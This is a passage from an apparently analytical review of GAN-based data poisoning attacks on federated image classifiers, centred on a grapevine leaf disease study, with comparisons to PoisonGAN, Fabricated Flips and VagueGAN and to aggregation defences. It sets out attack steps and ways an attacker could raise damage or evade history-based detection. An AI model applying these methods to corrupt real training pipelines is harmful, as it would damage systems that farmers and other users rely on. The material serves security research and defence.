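- $\nabla_x D_\theta(x+\delta)$ lists how much the discriminator's output changes with each of those values at the noisy image, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of that list as a vector, a measure of overall steepness.
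- $k$ is the preferred steepness. The penalty is the squared difference from it, averaged over real images and noise.
- $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the rest of the loss.

In most of their experiments, Kodali and colleagues set $k$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to about 10. A steepness of 4 then gives a penalty of $10 \times 3^2 = 90$, and a steepness of 1.2 gives a penalty of 0.4. Psychogyios and colleagues also used a $\lambda$ of 10 but do not report $k$ or $c$.

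DRAGAN mostly helps networks that are otherwise unstable. Kodali and colleagues measured the effect by inception score, which rewards images that are recognisable and varied. With DCGAN on CIFAR-10 and an equal number of discriminator updates, the score was 6.90 with DRAGAN's penalty and 6.99 without it. Across 100 randomly chosen pairs of networks, many badly matched, the penalty raised the average from 2.91 to 3.70. None of these tests used only a few hundred images. Psychogyios and colleagues write that the penalty made their generated leaves look more realistic and lowered FID, but they don't give the scores without it.

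The penalty may also reduce memorisation, because a discriminator that singles out each training image needs an output that changes sharply around it. Augmentation probably helps more. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar penalty from *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018), which pushes the discriminator's gradient at real images towards zero. When StyleGAN2 was trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, making this penalty much stronger improved its FID from 34.1 to 26.9, while DiffAugment lowered it to 14.5.

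### What an FID of 160 means

The FID of the generated leaf blight images fell from nearly 500 at epoch 5 to about 160 at epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Psychogyios and colleagues chose 80 epochs based on the images and their FID, and judged that training had roughly converged by then. They conclude that the model "generates realistic images that resemble the original dataset". They report similar results for the four-class GAN but give no FID figures for it.

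For a rough sense of scale, the table shows the best FID that Zhao and colleagues (first three rows) and Karras and colleagues (fourth row) obtained by training StyleGAN2 from scratch on other small datasets.

| Training images | Number | FID without augmentation | FID with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits of Barack Obama | 100 | 80 | 47 |
| Cat faces | 160 | 72 | 42 |
| Dog faces | 389 | 130 | 59 |
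| Faces from museum artworks | 1,336 | 57 | 18 |
| Grapevine leaf blight | about 323 | not reported | about 160 |

The leaf score is worse than every other score in the table, including those without augmentation. FID scores from different datasets are not strictly comparable, and StyleGAN2 is a much stronger network than DCGAN. The grapevine GAN may also have trained too briefly. Its discriminator processed about 26,000 real images in 80 passes over the 323-image dataset. Karras and colleagues set ADA to take about 500,000 images to raise its augmentation probability from 0 to 1.

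Some of the FID of 160 probably comes from the small sample. FID compares 2,048 features, and estimating how they vary together requires many more than 323 images. With too few, the score tends to be too high. Karras and colleagues measured this bias by scoring the training images, as if a generator had produced them, against the full collection of faces. The bias was negligible with 20,000 or more training images but dominated the score with 2,000 or fewer. With 1,000, ADA's output scored as well as the training images themselves, so FID could not be used to distinguish the two.

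Karras and colleagues prefer the kernel inception distance (KID) for small datasets because it does not have this bias. On the museum faces, ADA improved FID by a factor of three but KID by a factor of fifteen.

Psychogyios and colleagues do not report how many images they generated for the score, or whether they compared them with the attacker's 323 leaves or all 1,076. If they used the attacker's leaves, a generator that copied those leaves would score well. Copying the training images would also produce good scores in the first three rows of the table, although Zhao and colleagues did check their output against the nearest training images. If the sample size stayed the same, sample bias is unlikely to explain the fall from 500 to 160, so the generated leaves evidently did improve.

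Two more measurements would have made the score much easier to interpret. The FID between two random halves of the real leaf blight images would show how low a score could go with so few pictures. The FID between real leaf blight and real healthy leaves would show how large a gap of 160 is. If that second FID were below 160, the generated leaves would be further from real leaf blight than healthy leaves are. Without these two measurements, the score shows that the images improved, but not that they are realistic.

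### Whether the disease survives

Because FID ignores labels, a good overall score can hide a serious error in one class. Shah and Ghosh (2026) showed this in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, with generators that 50 clients trained together. When five clients labelled all their CIFAR-10 cats as dogs and gave those images five times the usual weight, the overall FID rose only from 52.6 to 52.9, but the FID for dogs rose from 58.4 to 84.1. With all 50 clients compromised, the overall FID was still only 56.0, while the FID for dogs reached 149.2.

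The grapevine GAN for the targeted attack avoids part of this problem because it trains only on leaf blight. But the generator could still produce a convincing leaf without the lesions. The label "healthy" would then be roughly correct, and the image would do little to poison the model. A simple check, which Psychogyios and colleagues do not report, would be to run the generated leaves through a classifier trained on clean data and count how many it identifies as leaf blight.

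### Whether poison has to look real

A mislabelled image affects how the model classifies real leaf blight to the extent that the image and real blight produce similar activations in the classifier. A person may notice smeared veins or an impossible leaf edge that do not affect the classifier's output. A generated leaf can also look perfect to a person but have a faint repeating texture that lets the classifier distinguish it from real leaves. FID does not show which is the case, because it uses the features of a network trained to recognise everyday objects, while the grapevine classifier is a small network trained on leaves.

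Some evidence suggests that realism is not essential. The grapevine attack worked despite the high FID, and Shejwalkar and colleagues lowered overall accuracy with noisy copies of existing examples. But almost any kind of misclassification can lower overall accuracy, whereas a targeted attack has to affect one disease in particular, so its images presumably need to resemble that disease more closely.

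Psychogyios and colleagues show samples from several stages of the generator's training, including epochs 5, 30, 50 and 80. They could have run the same attack with images from each stage to test whether the global model misclassifies more leaf blight as FID falls. If the crude leaves from epoch 30 worked as well as those from epoch 80, the attacker could stop training much earlier, and FID would be a poor guide to how dangerous a generator is.

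## Wrong labels on generated images: the two attacks and their effect

For both grapevine attacks, Psychogyios and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network to tell the four classes apart, with 30% of the clients compromised. Training lasted 50 rounds, by which point they judged the model had converged. In each round, a client did "two local training rounds", which presumably means two passes through its images. The server then combined the clients' models with FedAvg.

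### The targeted attack

The targeted attack is meant to make the global model classify leaf blight as healthy. It has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a GAN on the pooled leaf blight images of the compromised clients.
2. The attacker labels every generated image "healthy" and distributes the images among the compromised clients.
3. In each round, the compromised clients train on their original images and the generated ones together, and return their updates as usual.

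A compromised client therefore trains on contradictory examples, because its real images of leaf blight are labelled correctly and its generated ones are labelled "healthy". Unless the network learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, its predictions for real leaf blight shift towards "healthy". The clean clients have no mislabelled leaves, so their updates move the average back towards the correct label in every round.

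In the experiment, the global model classified 58% of leaf blight images as healthy, compared with 2.5% without an attack. The abstract gives 56%, and the paper does not explain the difference. If a fifth of the 1,076 leaf blight images were in the test set, the difference would be about 4 images, compared with a rise from about 5 misclassified images without an attack to about 125 with one.

Psychogyios and colleagues report that the network recognized the other classes about as well as before. Even without an attack, it was not especially good at some of them, and it often mistook black rot for black measles, which looks similar and has more images in the dataset.

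They also call the attack stealthy, partly because the damage is confined to one class. That is less convincing with four classes than with ten. Leaf blight makes up 23% of the dataset, so if the test set has the same mix, misclassifying another 55.5% of leaf blight images lowers overall accuracy by about 13 points. When Tolpegin and colleagues made a ten-class model misclassify every dog image, overall accuracy fell by only about 4 points. A vineyard operator who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice a 13-point drop. But since the poison is there from the start, the operator may never have seen a clean model.

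### The model degradation attack

For the degradation attack, the attacker trains the GAN on the compromised clients' images of all four classes. This generator has no class input, so the attacker cannot choose which disease an image will show. The attack does not need this choice, because each compromised client gives its generated images random labels. The rest of the procedure is the same as in the targeted attack.

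For about the first seven rounds, the global model classified every image as black measles, the most common class, which would give an accuracy of about 30% on a test set with the same class mix as the full dataset. It then began to learn, but Psychogyios and colleagues report that it ended up around 25–30 percentage points less accurate than a model trained without an attack. They give the drop as "up to 25%" in both the abstract and the conclusion.

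Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with either figure. The model had 50% accuracy after the degradation attack, and a repair step raised it to 62%, which Psychogyios and colleagues describe as the accuracy of a model that had not been attacked. That would make the loss 12 points, whereas a loss of 25 to 30 points would put the clean model at 75% to 80%. The numbers may come from different runs, but Psychogyios and colleagues do not say so, and the true loss could be anywhere from 12 to 30 points.

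Random labels are also an inefficient way to mislead a classifier. If all four labels are equally likely, a quarter of the generated images get the correct label by chance. Suppose a federation has 100 real images of black rot, and the attacker adds 100 realistic generated ones with random labels. About 125 of the 200 images have the correct label, and about 25 have each of the three wrong labels. However many images the attacker adds, "black rot" remains the most common label for leaves that look like black rot, so a classifier that learned these frequencies perfectly would make no extra mistakes.

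The damage must therefore come from the limits of real training. Random labels make the error signal noisier, and a network with enough parameters can memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning what the classes look like. *FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on the network's feature space. With clean labels, images of one class form a fairly compact group, and different classes lie in different directions. Random labels mix images from several classes under one name, so the directions begin to overlap, and the overlap grows with the share of wrong labels.

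An attacker could probably do more harm by choosing the wrong labels deliberately than by assigning them at random. Psychogyios and colleagues cite experiments on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in which choosing which labels to flip by each example's distance from the boundary between classes did more damage than flipping labels at random. They did not try a similar strategy. An attacker could give each generated image the label to which a clean classifier assigns the lowest probability, or use the same wrong label for every image of a class, as the targeted attack does for leaf blight.

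### How many labels are wrong

Psychogyios and colleagues do not calculate what share of the leaf blight images have the wrong label, but a rough estimate is simple. Suppose each client holds $n$ images of the source class, here leaf blight, and a share $\alpha$ of the clients each add $m$ mislabelled images of it. Per client in the federation, there are then on average $n$ correctly labelled images and $\alpha m$ mislabelled ones, so the share with the wrong label is

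$$s = \frac{\alpha m}{n + \alpha m}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $m = n$, this is 23%. The wrong labels become a majority only when $m$ exceeds $n/\alpha$, or about $3.3n$. If the attacker controlled 10% of the clients, each compromised client would have to add more than ten images per original for a majority. The table shows the figures for 30% and how much a compromised client's training set grows.

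| Generated images per leaf blight original | Leaf blight images labelled "healthy" | Growth of the client's training set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 12% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 38% | 46% |
| 3.3 | 50% | 77% |
| 4.6 | 58% | 107% |

The formula treats the federation as one pooled dataset. This is reasonable if all clients have a similar mix of classes and take part in every round. Local training also has to be short, because averaging separately trained networks resembles training on the combined data only while the networks stay close to each other. In the grapevine experiment, the clients have a similar mix of classes, and two passes per round is fairly short. The paper doesn't mention random selection of clients, so all of them probably took part in every round.

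Each image should also have about the same influence on the global model. This roughly holds if the server takes a plain average and every client makes the same number of passes over its data, since a client with more images takes more training steps and moves its parameters further. If the server also weights clients by dataset size, dataset size counts twice, and the effective share of wrong labels at $m = n$ rises from 23% to about 26%. If all clients take the same number of steps, the share falls to about 20.5%. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about $m$, which could have any value.

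The formula also gives a generated leaf image the same weight as a real one. If the network can distinguish them, the effective share of wrong labels is lower than the calculated share.

### Why the model misclassified 58%

The share of wrong labels can differ from the share of wrong answers. Suppose that generated and real leaf blight look the same to the network, and 23% of these images are labeled "healthy". A perfectly trained classifier would give "healthy" a probability of 23% for each such leaf. It outputs the most probable class, so it would still classify all of them as leaf blight. Once more than 50% of the labels were wrong, it would classify all of them as healthy. The error would jump from 0% to 100%, and a result of 58% would never occur.

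In federated GANs, by contrast, Shah and Ghosh found that the damage from label flipping grows linearly with the effective strength of the poisoning. This makes sense because a generator is trained to reproduce the whole mixture of images under a label and does not have to pick the most common one, so a few more wrong labels produce a few more wrong images.

Experiments with real classifiers show both sharp and gradual declines in accuracy. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026), a study of federated learning on eye scans with unreliable labels, tested FedAvg with asymmetric noise, in which the wrong labels for a class tend to fall on particular other classes. In one setting, accuracy was 95.3% with 40% noise and 80.8% with 50%, then fell to 34.3% with 60%. In another setting, where the model was somewhat less accurate even with clean labels, accuracy fell more slowly, from 80.9% with 50% noise to 73.0% with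 60% and 56.8% with 70%. The noise rates seem to apply only to clients with noisy labels, so the share of wrong labels in the whole federation would have been lower.

Ordinary label flipping can also succeed with far less than a majority. When Tolpegin and colleagues compromised 30% of their clients, 30% of the source class had the wrong label, and source recall fell by 19.9 to 49.5 points across the six class pairs. Random client selection probably caused some of this drop. It gave compromised clients a majority in about 15% of rounds, and one such round near the end could do a lot of damage. If all the grapevine clients took part in every round, the attacker in that study could not have gained a majority by chance.

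The 58% misclassification rate has a few possible explanations. The simplest is that the attacker added many generated images. With more than 3.3 for each original leaf blight image, wrong labels would be in the majority, and an imperfect network might misclassify 58% of the leaves instead of all of them. But that many images would be hard to reconcile with the limit on training time.

Wrong labels can also outnumber correct ones for some kinds of leaves while remaining a minority overall, because GANs rarely reproduce all the variety in their training data. Suppose the generated images resemble only the half of real leaf blight images that show large brown patches, and the attacker adds two generated images for each original it holds. For every 100 leaf blight originals in the federation, this adds 60 mislabelled images that resemble only 50 of the originals. The wrong labels make up 38%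 of all leaf blight images but 55% of those with large patches, so even the perfectly trained classifier would misclassify half of all leaf blight.

To reach 58% this way, the attacker would need at least 1.9 images per original, which would enlarge each compromised client's training set by about 45%. That is still a large increase, though Psychogyios and colleagues may find it acceptable. Some loss of variety could therefore help the attacker, but a generator that had collapsed to a handful of pictures would not help, because its images would outnumber the originals for only a few kinds of leaf.

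A third possibility is that the network was far from the ideal. It was small, confused two of the diseases even without an attack, and was trained on at most 4,639 images. Such a network may classify many leaves with low confidence, and a moderate number of wrong labels, along with the larger overall number of "healthy" examples, could make it label more than half of them "healthy". In that case, far fewer generated images might be enough. The published results are compatible with all three explanations, and more than one could apply.

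### What the experiment leaves out

Knowing $m$ would narrow this down considerably. Several other details and tests are also missing:

- **Number of clients.** With ten clients, each would have about 464 images, and with 100 clients, about 46, of which 11 would show leaf blight. Local training on so few images is much noisier. The introduction mentions experiments with different numbers of clients, but the paper gives no separate results for them.
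- **Repeated runs.** Psychogyios and colleagues report no averages over several runs or measures of spread. Tolpegin and colleagues averaged most of their results over ten runs, and *OCT-FedSIR* used three. A rise from 2.5% to 58% is too large to be chance, but another run might give 45% or 70%.
- **Non-IID data.** If leaf blight is common in only a few vineyards, $\alpha$ in the formula should be the compromised clients' share of all leaf blight images, and $m/n$ the number of generated images per leaf blight original that they hold. An attacker with 60% of those images would need only about 1.7 generated images per original for a majority. An attacker whose vineyards had no leaf blight could not train the generator at all.
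- **Other classes and datasets.** Four classes allow twelve combinations of source and target, and the experiment covers one. The choice could matter a good deal. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* describes an attack that picks the target label with the smallest gradient, meaning the label that the model needs to change least to learn. Psychogyios and colleagues leave additional datasets for future work.

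The most important omission is a comparison with simpler attacks, such as ordinary label flipping, in which 30% of the clients in the same federation would relabel their leaf blight images as healthy. If that had also made the model misclassify about 58% of leaf blight images, the generator's only advantage would be that attackers could use it without changing stored labels.

The closest available comparison is Tolpegin and colleagues' work on ordinary label flipping, and it gives little reason to think that generated images are more harmful than real ones. With 30% of clients compromised, recall fell from 69.2% to 19.7% for dogs, a relative drop of 72%, and from 86.9% to 58.2% for coats, a relative drop of 33%. The grapevine attack made the model miss about 57% of the leaf blight it would otherwise have recognised, assuming that it rarely confused leaf blight with the other two diseases.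 This falls between the two drops from ordinary label flipping. The datasets, networks and numbers of classes all differ, so the comparison is loose.

Another useful test would have been to replace the generated images with an equal number of mislabelled copies of real leaf blight images. Any difference in the result would then come from the images themselves. If the copies did more damage, the reason would probably be flaws in the generated leaves, and if the generated leaves did more damage, it would probably be their extra variety.

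The degradation attack needs a different control, because poor generated images might lower accuracy even with correct labels. Its generator does not output a class, so the attacker would have to train a separate GAN for each class, as the targeted attack already does for leaf blight, and add the images under their true labels. Any loss of accuracy in that run would come from the images, so the further loss with random labels would be due to the labels.

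## Starting in the first round or waiting for the global model

The grapevine attacker trains the GAN before federated learning begins, so the compromised clients can start using mislabelled images in the first round. Earlier attackers used the global model as the GAN's discriminator, so they had to wait until it was accurate enough to be useful. Psychogyios and colleagues consider the early start an advantage because the attacker loses no time. They also argue that a server could catch a late attack by checking each client's history.

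### The global model as a discriminator

The earlier design began as an attack on privacy. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, showed that a participant in shared training could generate images resembling data that only another participant held. In one of their examples, the victim has handwritten 3s and the attacker has none. The attack works as follows:

1. Everyone trains normally until the shared model and the local models pass a chosen level of accuracy.
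2. The attacker downloads the shared model and uses a copy of it as the discriminator.
3. The attacker trains a generator to produce images that the copy classifies as 3s.
4. The attacker labels these images as an extra, made-up class, trains a local model on them and uploads the result.
5. The victim trains on real 3s, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

In step 4, the attacker already trains the shared model on mislabelled generated images, but does so to get better images. The victim trains the model to label real 3s as "3", and the attacker trains it to label generated ones as the made-up class. The model therefore learns to distinguish real 3s from generated ones, as a discriminator does. Hitaj and colleagues found that the images were much clearer with the made-up class than without it.

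The attacker does not need any real data. In a test on 400 photographs of 40 people, each of 40 honest participants held one person's photographs. The attacker, a 41st participant with no photographs, still reconstructed the victim's face.

However, the generator can learn only what the shared model has learned. To imitate class $a$, it in effect lowers

$$-\log p_a\big(G(z);\,w_t\big)$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that the model with parameters $w_t$ assigns to class $a$. An untrained ten-class model assigns roughly 0.1 to every class. The generator can raise that number, but only by producing whatever patterns the random parameters happen to favour. Hitaj and colleagues noticed that their generator began to work well once the model reached 80% accuracy. When they added so much privacy noise that the model could not learn, the generator failed too.

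In the grapevine experiment, a generator that depended on the global model would have learned little about leaf blight until about the eighth round, when that model stopped classifying every image as black measles.

The wait may be short. The small network that McMahan and colleagues trained on IID handwritten digits reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds, so it must have passed 80% sooner. The grapevine classifier might never have reached 80%, because its accuracy without an attack was somewhere between 62% and 80%, according to the paper's figures. But the 80% figure comes from work on digits, and a less accurate model may be good enough for other images.

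### From reconstruction to poisoning

In *Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning using Generative Adversarial Nets*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used the same idea to damage the global model. Their attacker behaves like a normal client while secretly training a GAN to imitate other clients' data, then uses the generated images to produce poisoned updates. They report that the global model scored above 80% on both its normal task and the attacker's.

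*PoisonGAN* (2021) developed this into a general method. In each round, the attacker uses the latest global model to improve the generator, a procedure called Data_Gen. The attacker then gives the generated images false labels, trains on them, and scales up the resulting update before sending it. *PoisonGAN* reports that the method worked for both label flipping and backdoors. According to Psychogyios and colleagues, the experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and the server applied plain federated averaging. The next section covers other researchers' later comparisons of PoisonGAN with other attacks.

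*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* states that the method's main advantage is that the attacker does not need access to clients' data. In *GAN-Based Privacy Abuse Attack on Federated Learning in IoT Networks*, Hao, Hussain and colleagues (2024) later applied a similar attack to network traffic as well as handwritten digits. Their attacker also poses as an ordinary participant, imitates the others' data with a GAN and then poisons the training.

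The scaling step gives an attacker a second reason to wait. Suppose $K$ clients of equal size take part in a round, client $i$ changes the parameters by $d_i$, and the attacker, client $m$, multiplies its own change by $\gamma$. The server's average is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\Big(\gamma\, d_m + \sum_{i \neq m} d_i\Big)$$

With ten clients and $\gamma = 10$, averaging leaves the attacker's change at full size. Early in training, the other nine clients also make large changes, which partly cancel the attacker's. Once the model has nearly converged, their changes are close to zero, so the new global model is almost exactly the one the attacker trained. The grapevine attacker cannot scale updates, so it gains nothing from waiting for the model to converge.

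### What an early generator costs

A GAN trained on the compromised clients' own images does not need the global model, but it can only imitate classes the attacker has real images of. This limit matters little when every client has a similar mix of classes, as in the grapevine experiment, but it matters a great deal when one vineyard has black rot and another has leaf blight. An attacker who uses the global model can imitate a disease that appears only in other clients' vineyards. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) includes such an attack, in which a conditional GAN generates digits missing from the compromised client's dataset and the attacker gives them wrong labels.

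To start poisoning in the first round, the attacker must compromise the clients, pool their images and train the GAN before that round begins. An attacker who breaks in at round 20 could use either method, because a partly trained global model already exists.

The grapevine generator also stays the same throughout, whereas PoisonGAN's changes with the global model. As the poison takes effect, the global model recognises fewer leaf blight images, and an updated generator would produce more of the kinds that the model still recognises. This could make the later poison more effective, although the generator would also be learning from a model that the attack had made worse.

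The greatest benefit of the grapevine design may be that it doesn't require access to the global model's parameters, rather than anything to do with timing. To use the global model as a discriminator, an attacker has to read its parameters and compute gradients through it. An attacker who can only view a client's images and upload new ones cannot do that, but can still train a GAN on another computer.

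### Poisoning without any real images

*Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who has no images. The attacker joins an open federation with fake clients, receives the global model each round, and uses the model to make images that will mislead it. The images do not have to look like anything in particular, because the aim is only to lower overall accuracy.

The attack has two variants, DFA-R and DFA-G. DFA-R passes an image of random pixels through a single convolutional layer and trains that layer until the global model assigns equal probability to every class. The attacker then labels the resulting images as one randomly chosen class. DFA-G chooses a class at the start, such as "truck", and trains a small generator to produce images that the global model is confident are not trucks, which the attacker then labels "truck".

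Both variants then train a local model with an additional penalty, meant to make the poisoned update look like an ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \lVert w - w(t) \rVert_2 - \lVert w(t) - w(t-1) \rVert_2$$

Here $w$ is the model in training, and $w(t)$ and $w(t-1)$ are the two latest global models. Huang and colleagues write that this keeps the size of the update similar to that of the global model's last change. But the second term does not depend on $w$, so as written it has no effect on training, and the formula just discourages large updates. On Fashion-MNIST, the formula still raised the share of DFA-R updates that got past the mKrum defence from 42% to 70%. Changing the training objective requires control of the client's software, which the grapevine attacker does not have.

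Huang and colleagues simulated 100 clients with non-IID data, 20 of them malicious. The server picked ten clients at random in each round and always used robust aggregation. mKrum and Bulyan discard whole updates that lie far from the others, while trimmed mean and median limit extreme values one parameter at a time. The table gives the global model's highest accuracy during an attack, in per cent, averaged over three runs. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

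| Dataset (accuracy with no attack or defence) | Variant | mKrum | Bulyan | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (82) | DFA-R | 52.6 | 70.8 | 21.9 | 62.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (82) | DFA-G | 64.3 | 59.8 | 51.3 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50) | DFA-R | 24.6 | 22.2 | 14.4 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (50) | DFA-G | 24.4 | 21.7 | 12.5 | 23.8 |
| SVHN (86) | DFA-R | 60.3 | 19.3 | 42.1 | 68.1 |
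| SVHN (86) | DFA-G | 26.4 | 42.7 | 41.1 | 65.1 |

Huang and colleagues write that the attacks halved accuracy in most settings. They did so in 14 of these 24 cases, including all eight on CIFAR-10 but only one of eight on Fashion-MNIST. Some of the loss comes from the defences, because the baseline is a model trained without a defence. Median aggregation, for example, gives low accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 data even without an attack.

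The attack was relatively weak in the first rounds, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the early global model. To test whether the global model was needed to shape the images, they also used untrained layers and generators with random parameters. Training raised DFA-R's relative reduction in accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 37% to 73% against trimmed mean, but lowered it from 24% to 14% against Bulyan. On CIFAR-10, training made little difference to DFA-R, raising the reduction from 71.1% to 71.2% against trimmed mean and from 50.0% to 50.8% against mKrum. Training improved DFA-G in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 13 points.

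Huang and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that training against the global model is necessary. For DFA-R on CIFAR-10, images made without the global model did nearly as much damage, and an attacker could have made them before the first round. The result does not show whether such images would also work in a targeted attack.

They also replaced the synthetic images with real ones under the same chosen label, and the real images did less damage. This is one of the few direct comparisons between real and synthetic poison. But the result does not apply to the grapevine attack, because these synthetic images were designed to mislead the model, while the grapevine GAN is trained only to imitate real leaves.

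### Whether an early start matters

Tolpegin and colleagues tested the timing of ordinary label flipping. By round 75 of 200, accuracy was improving only slowly. In one set of experiments, compromised clients took part only before round 75, and in another only from round 75 onwards.

Early poisoning did almost no lasting damage. Recall for the source class fell during the attack, recovered quickly once it stopped, and ended at roughly the level of a model that had never been attacked. A few CIFAR-10 runs took an extra 50 to 100 rounds to converge, but they also recovered. With late poisoning, recall fell sharply whenever the server drew many compromised clients and rose again when it drew fewer. In the paper's CIFAR-10 example, the final recall was about 10 points lower than without poisoning.

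The last round alone had a large effect on recall. When it included at least one compromised client, recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when it included none. The largest gap was for coats labelled as shirts, where recall was 51.5% with a compromised client in the last round and 89.6% without one. If a round had three or four more compromised clients than the one before, recall could drop by 40 to 60 points, and it could rise by as much when their number fell again.

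*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, summarises these results as showing that late poison is much more effective than early poison. But the early attack stopped 125 rounds before training ended, while the late attack continued to the end, so the experiments mostly show that an attacker should keep poisoning until training ends. They do not compare an attack running from round 1 to 200 with one running from round 75 to 200. The grapevine attack starts early and never stops, so its early start does not put it at a disadvantage.

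The early start may not help much either. Suppose each round of poison shifts the global model by $p$, and ordinary training removes a fraction $\rho$ of the accumulated shift. After $T$ poisoned rounds, the shift is

$$s_T = \frac{p}{\rho}\big(1 - (1-\rho)^T\big)$$

and it approaches a limit of $p/\rho$. If $\rho$ is 10%, an attack on all 50 rounds of the grapevine training reaches 99.5% of the limit. Starting in round 8 gives 98.9%, and starting in round 26 still gives 93%. An attack that covers only the first 25 rounds ends at about 7%. The true value of $\rho$ is unknown, and a real network does not forget at a constant rate, but the quick recoveries that Tolpegin and colleagues saw suggest that it is not tiny.

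This reasoning would fail if early poison changed what the network learned in a way that later training could not undo. Accuracy was flat in the first seven grapevine rounds, which may be relevant. If a clean model leaves that plateau sooner than a poisoned one, early poison delays learning, as it did in a few of the CIFAR-10 runs. If every run has the same plateau, poisoning those rounds may have achieved nothing. Psychogyios and colleagues do not compare how long the plateau lasts with and without an attack.

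Psychogyios and colleagues poison from the first round in every experiment, so they show that an attacker can start then, but not that starting early does more damage than waiting. A simple test would be to start poisoning with the same generated images at round 1, 8, 26 or 45 and compare the final models.

Some attackers start late. *Clean label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT* describes an attack that leaves labels correct and makes barely visible changes to the images. The attack begins when the model is about to converge, to make success more likely.

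An attacker who can choose when compromised clients are available should also favour later rounds. Starting in round 75, Tolpegin and colleagues gave each place in a round a fixed chance of going to a compromised client, and tested chances from 60% to 90%. Higher chances lowered recall more when at least 10% of clients were compromised. Choosing when clients are available matters for phones, which join and leave, but not for ten vineyards that take part in every round.

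### Checks on a client's history

The argument about history is plausible if the server compares each client's updates with that client's earlier ones. A client that behaves normally for 20 rounds and then begins poisoning may stand out, while one that poisons from the first round has no clean past to compare with. PoisonGAN's scaled updates should be especially easy to spot this way, because they suddenly become larger. But the scaling causes most of that jump, and a late attacker could avoid it by not scaling the updates and adding a few more images each round. Honest clients' updates can change too, for example when a disease reaches a vineyard halfway through the season.

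Psychogyios and colleagues tested three defences (median, trimmed mean and Krum), all of which compare the clients' updates within a single round. They did not test any check that uses information from earlier rounds.

Checks that compare clients with each other over many rounds should work better when the attack starts early. Suppose poison shifts some feature of a client's update by 0.3 standard deviations of its normal round-to-round variation. The shift is hard to detect in one update, but it is the same every time while random variation averages out, so after $T$ poisoned rounds the average lies $0.3\sqrt{T}$ standard errors from normal. By round 50, an attacker who started in round 1 has sent 50 poisoned updates, and their average is 2.1 standard errors from normal. One who started in round 26 has sent 25, and their average is 1.5 standard errors from normal. The advantage of an early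 start for detection is smaller with non-IID data, because honest clients also differ persistently from each other.

Tolpegin and colleagues provide some evidence that this can work. They collected updates from rounds 10 to 200, when each client would have sent about 19, and examined only the parameters connected to the output for the source class. When they reduced these to two dimensions, the poisoned updates formed a visibly separate group, even when only one client in 50 was compromised. The method did not depend on any client changing its behaviour. However, they used IID data and ordinary label flipping. The grapevine updates might be harder to separate because the compromised clients also train on correctly labelled leaf blight.

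A late start can help an attacker if the server trusts clients more after a record of good updates. PoisonGAN's attacker would build that record while waiting for the global model to improve, whereas a client that poisons from the first round would never have one.

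## Generators designed to produce harmful training images

The grapevine GAN is an ordinary image generator whose images do harm mainly because the attacker mislabels them. Three other attacks change the generator itself. VagueGAN and PCDM keep the labels correct but generate poor images that a classifier learns badly from. PoiCGAN generates images of one class under the label of another. In all three attacks, compromised clients discard their original data and train only on generated images, which the rules of the grapevine attack do not allow.

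### VagueGAN and its suppression factor

VagueGAN, by Sun and colleagues, is a conditional GAN that produces blurred and noisy versions of a client's images to lower accuracy across all classes. The attacker trains it on the client's data and generates one image for each original, so counting the images or labels should not reveal the attack.

The loss function contains a suppression factor $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, which is meant to hold the generator back:

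$$\min_G \max_D V(G,D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_d}[\log (1+\kappa) D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - (1+\kappa) D(G(z)))]$$

With $\kappa = 0$ this is the ordinary GAN objective. Sun and colleagues derive the following relation between the distribution of generated images, $p_g$, and that of real images, $p_d$, when training reaches its optimum:

$$p_g(x) = \frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}\, p_d(x)$$

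They conclude that a larger $\kappa$ moves the generated images further from the real ones. The equation can't hold for any $\kappa$ above 0, because $p_g$ and $p_d$ are probability densities and each must integrate to 1. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the right-hand side integrates to 0.67. The formula would not describe noisy images anyway, since it multiplies the density of every image by the same number, which leaves their relative likelihoods unchanged.

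The mistake is assuming that the discriminator outputs 0.5 when it can no longer distinguish real images from generated ones. Substituting $D' = (1+\kappa)D$ into the loss gives the ordinary GAN objective, with $D'$ in place of $D$. The best $D'$ is $p_d/(p_d+p_g)$, and the generator does best when $p_g = p_d$. At that point $D'$ is 0.5, so with $\kappa = 0.2$ the discriminator itself outputs 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. The suppression factor therefore rescales the discriminator's output but doesn't change the generator's ideal output. An expanded version of the paper, which adds two datasets, still contains the incorrect equation.

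When Sun and colleagues raised $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.4 on Fashion-MNIST, however, the attack did more damage and the poisoned updates became easier to separate from clean ones. They trained these generators for 400 epochs, but they estimate that VagueGAN needs about 1,000 to converge on that dataset. The argument about the optimum applies only once the generator has converged, and $\kappa$ can still affect training before then.

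The parameter $\kappa$ changes how strongly the generator responds to the discriminator. If the discriminator ends in a sigmoid and $\kappa$ is 0.2, a generated image that scores 0.5 produces a training signal 1.5 times as strong as in an ordinary GAN. At a score of 0.8, the signal is six times as strong. Above 0.83, the logarithm is undefined, so the code must handle those scores another way. This uneven signal could easily make training less stable and the images noisier.

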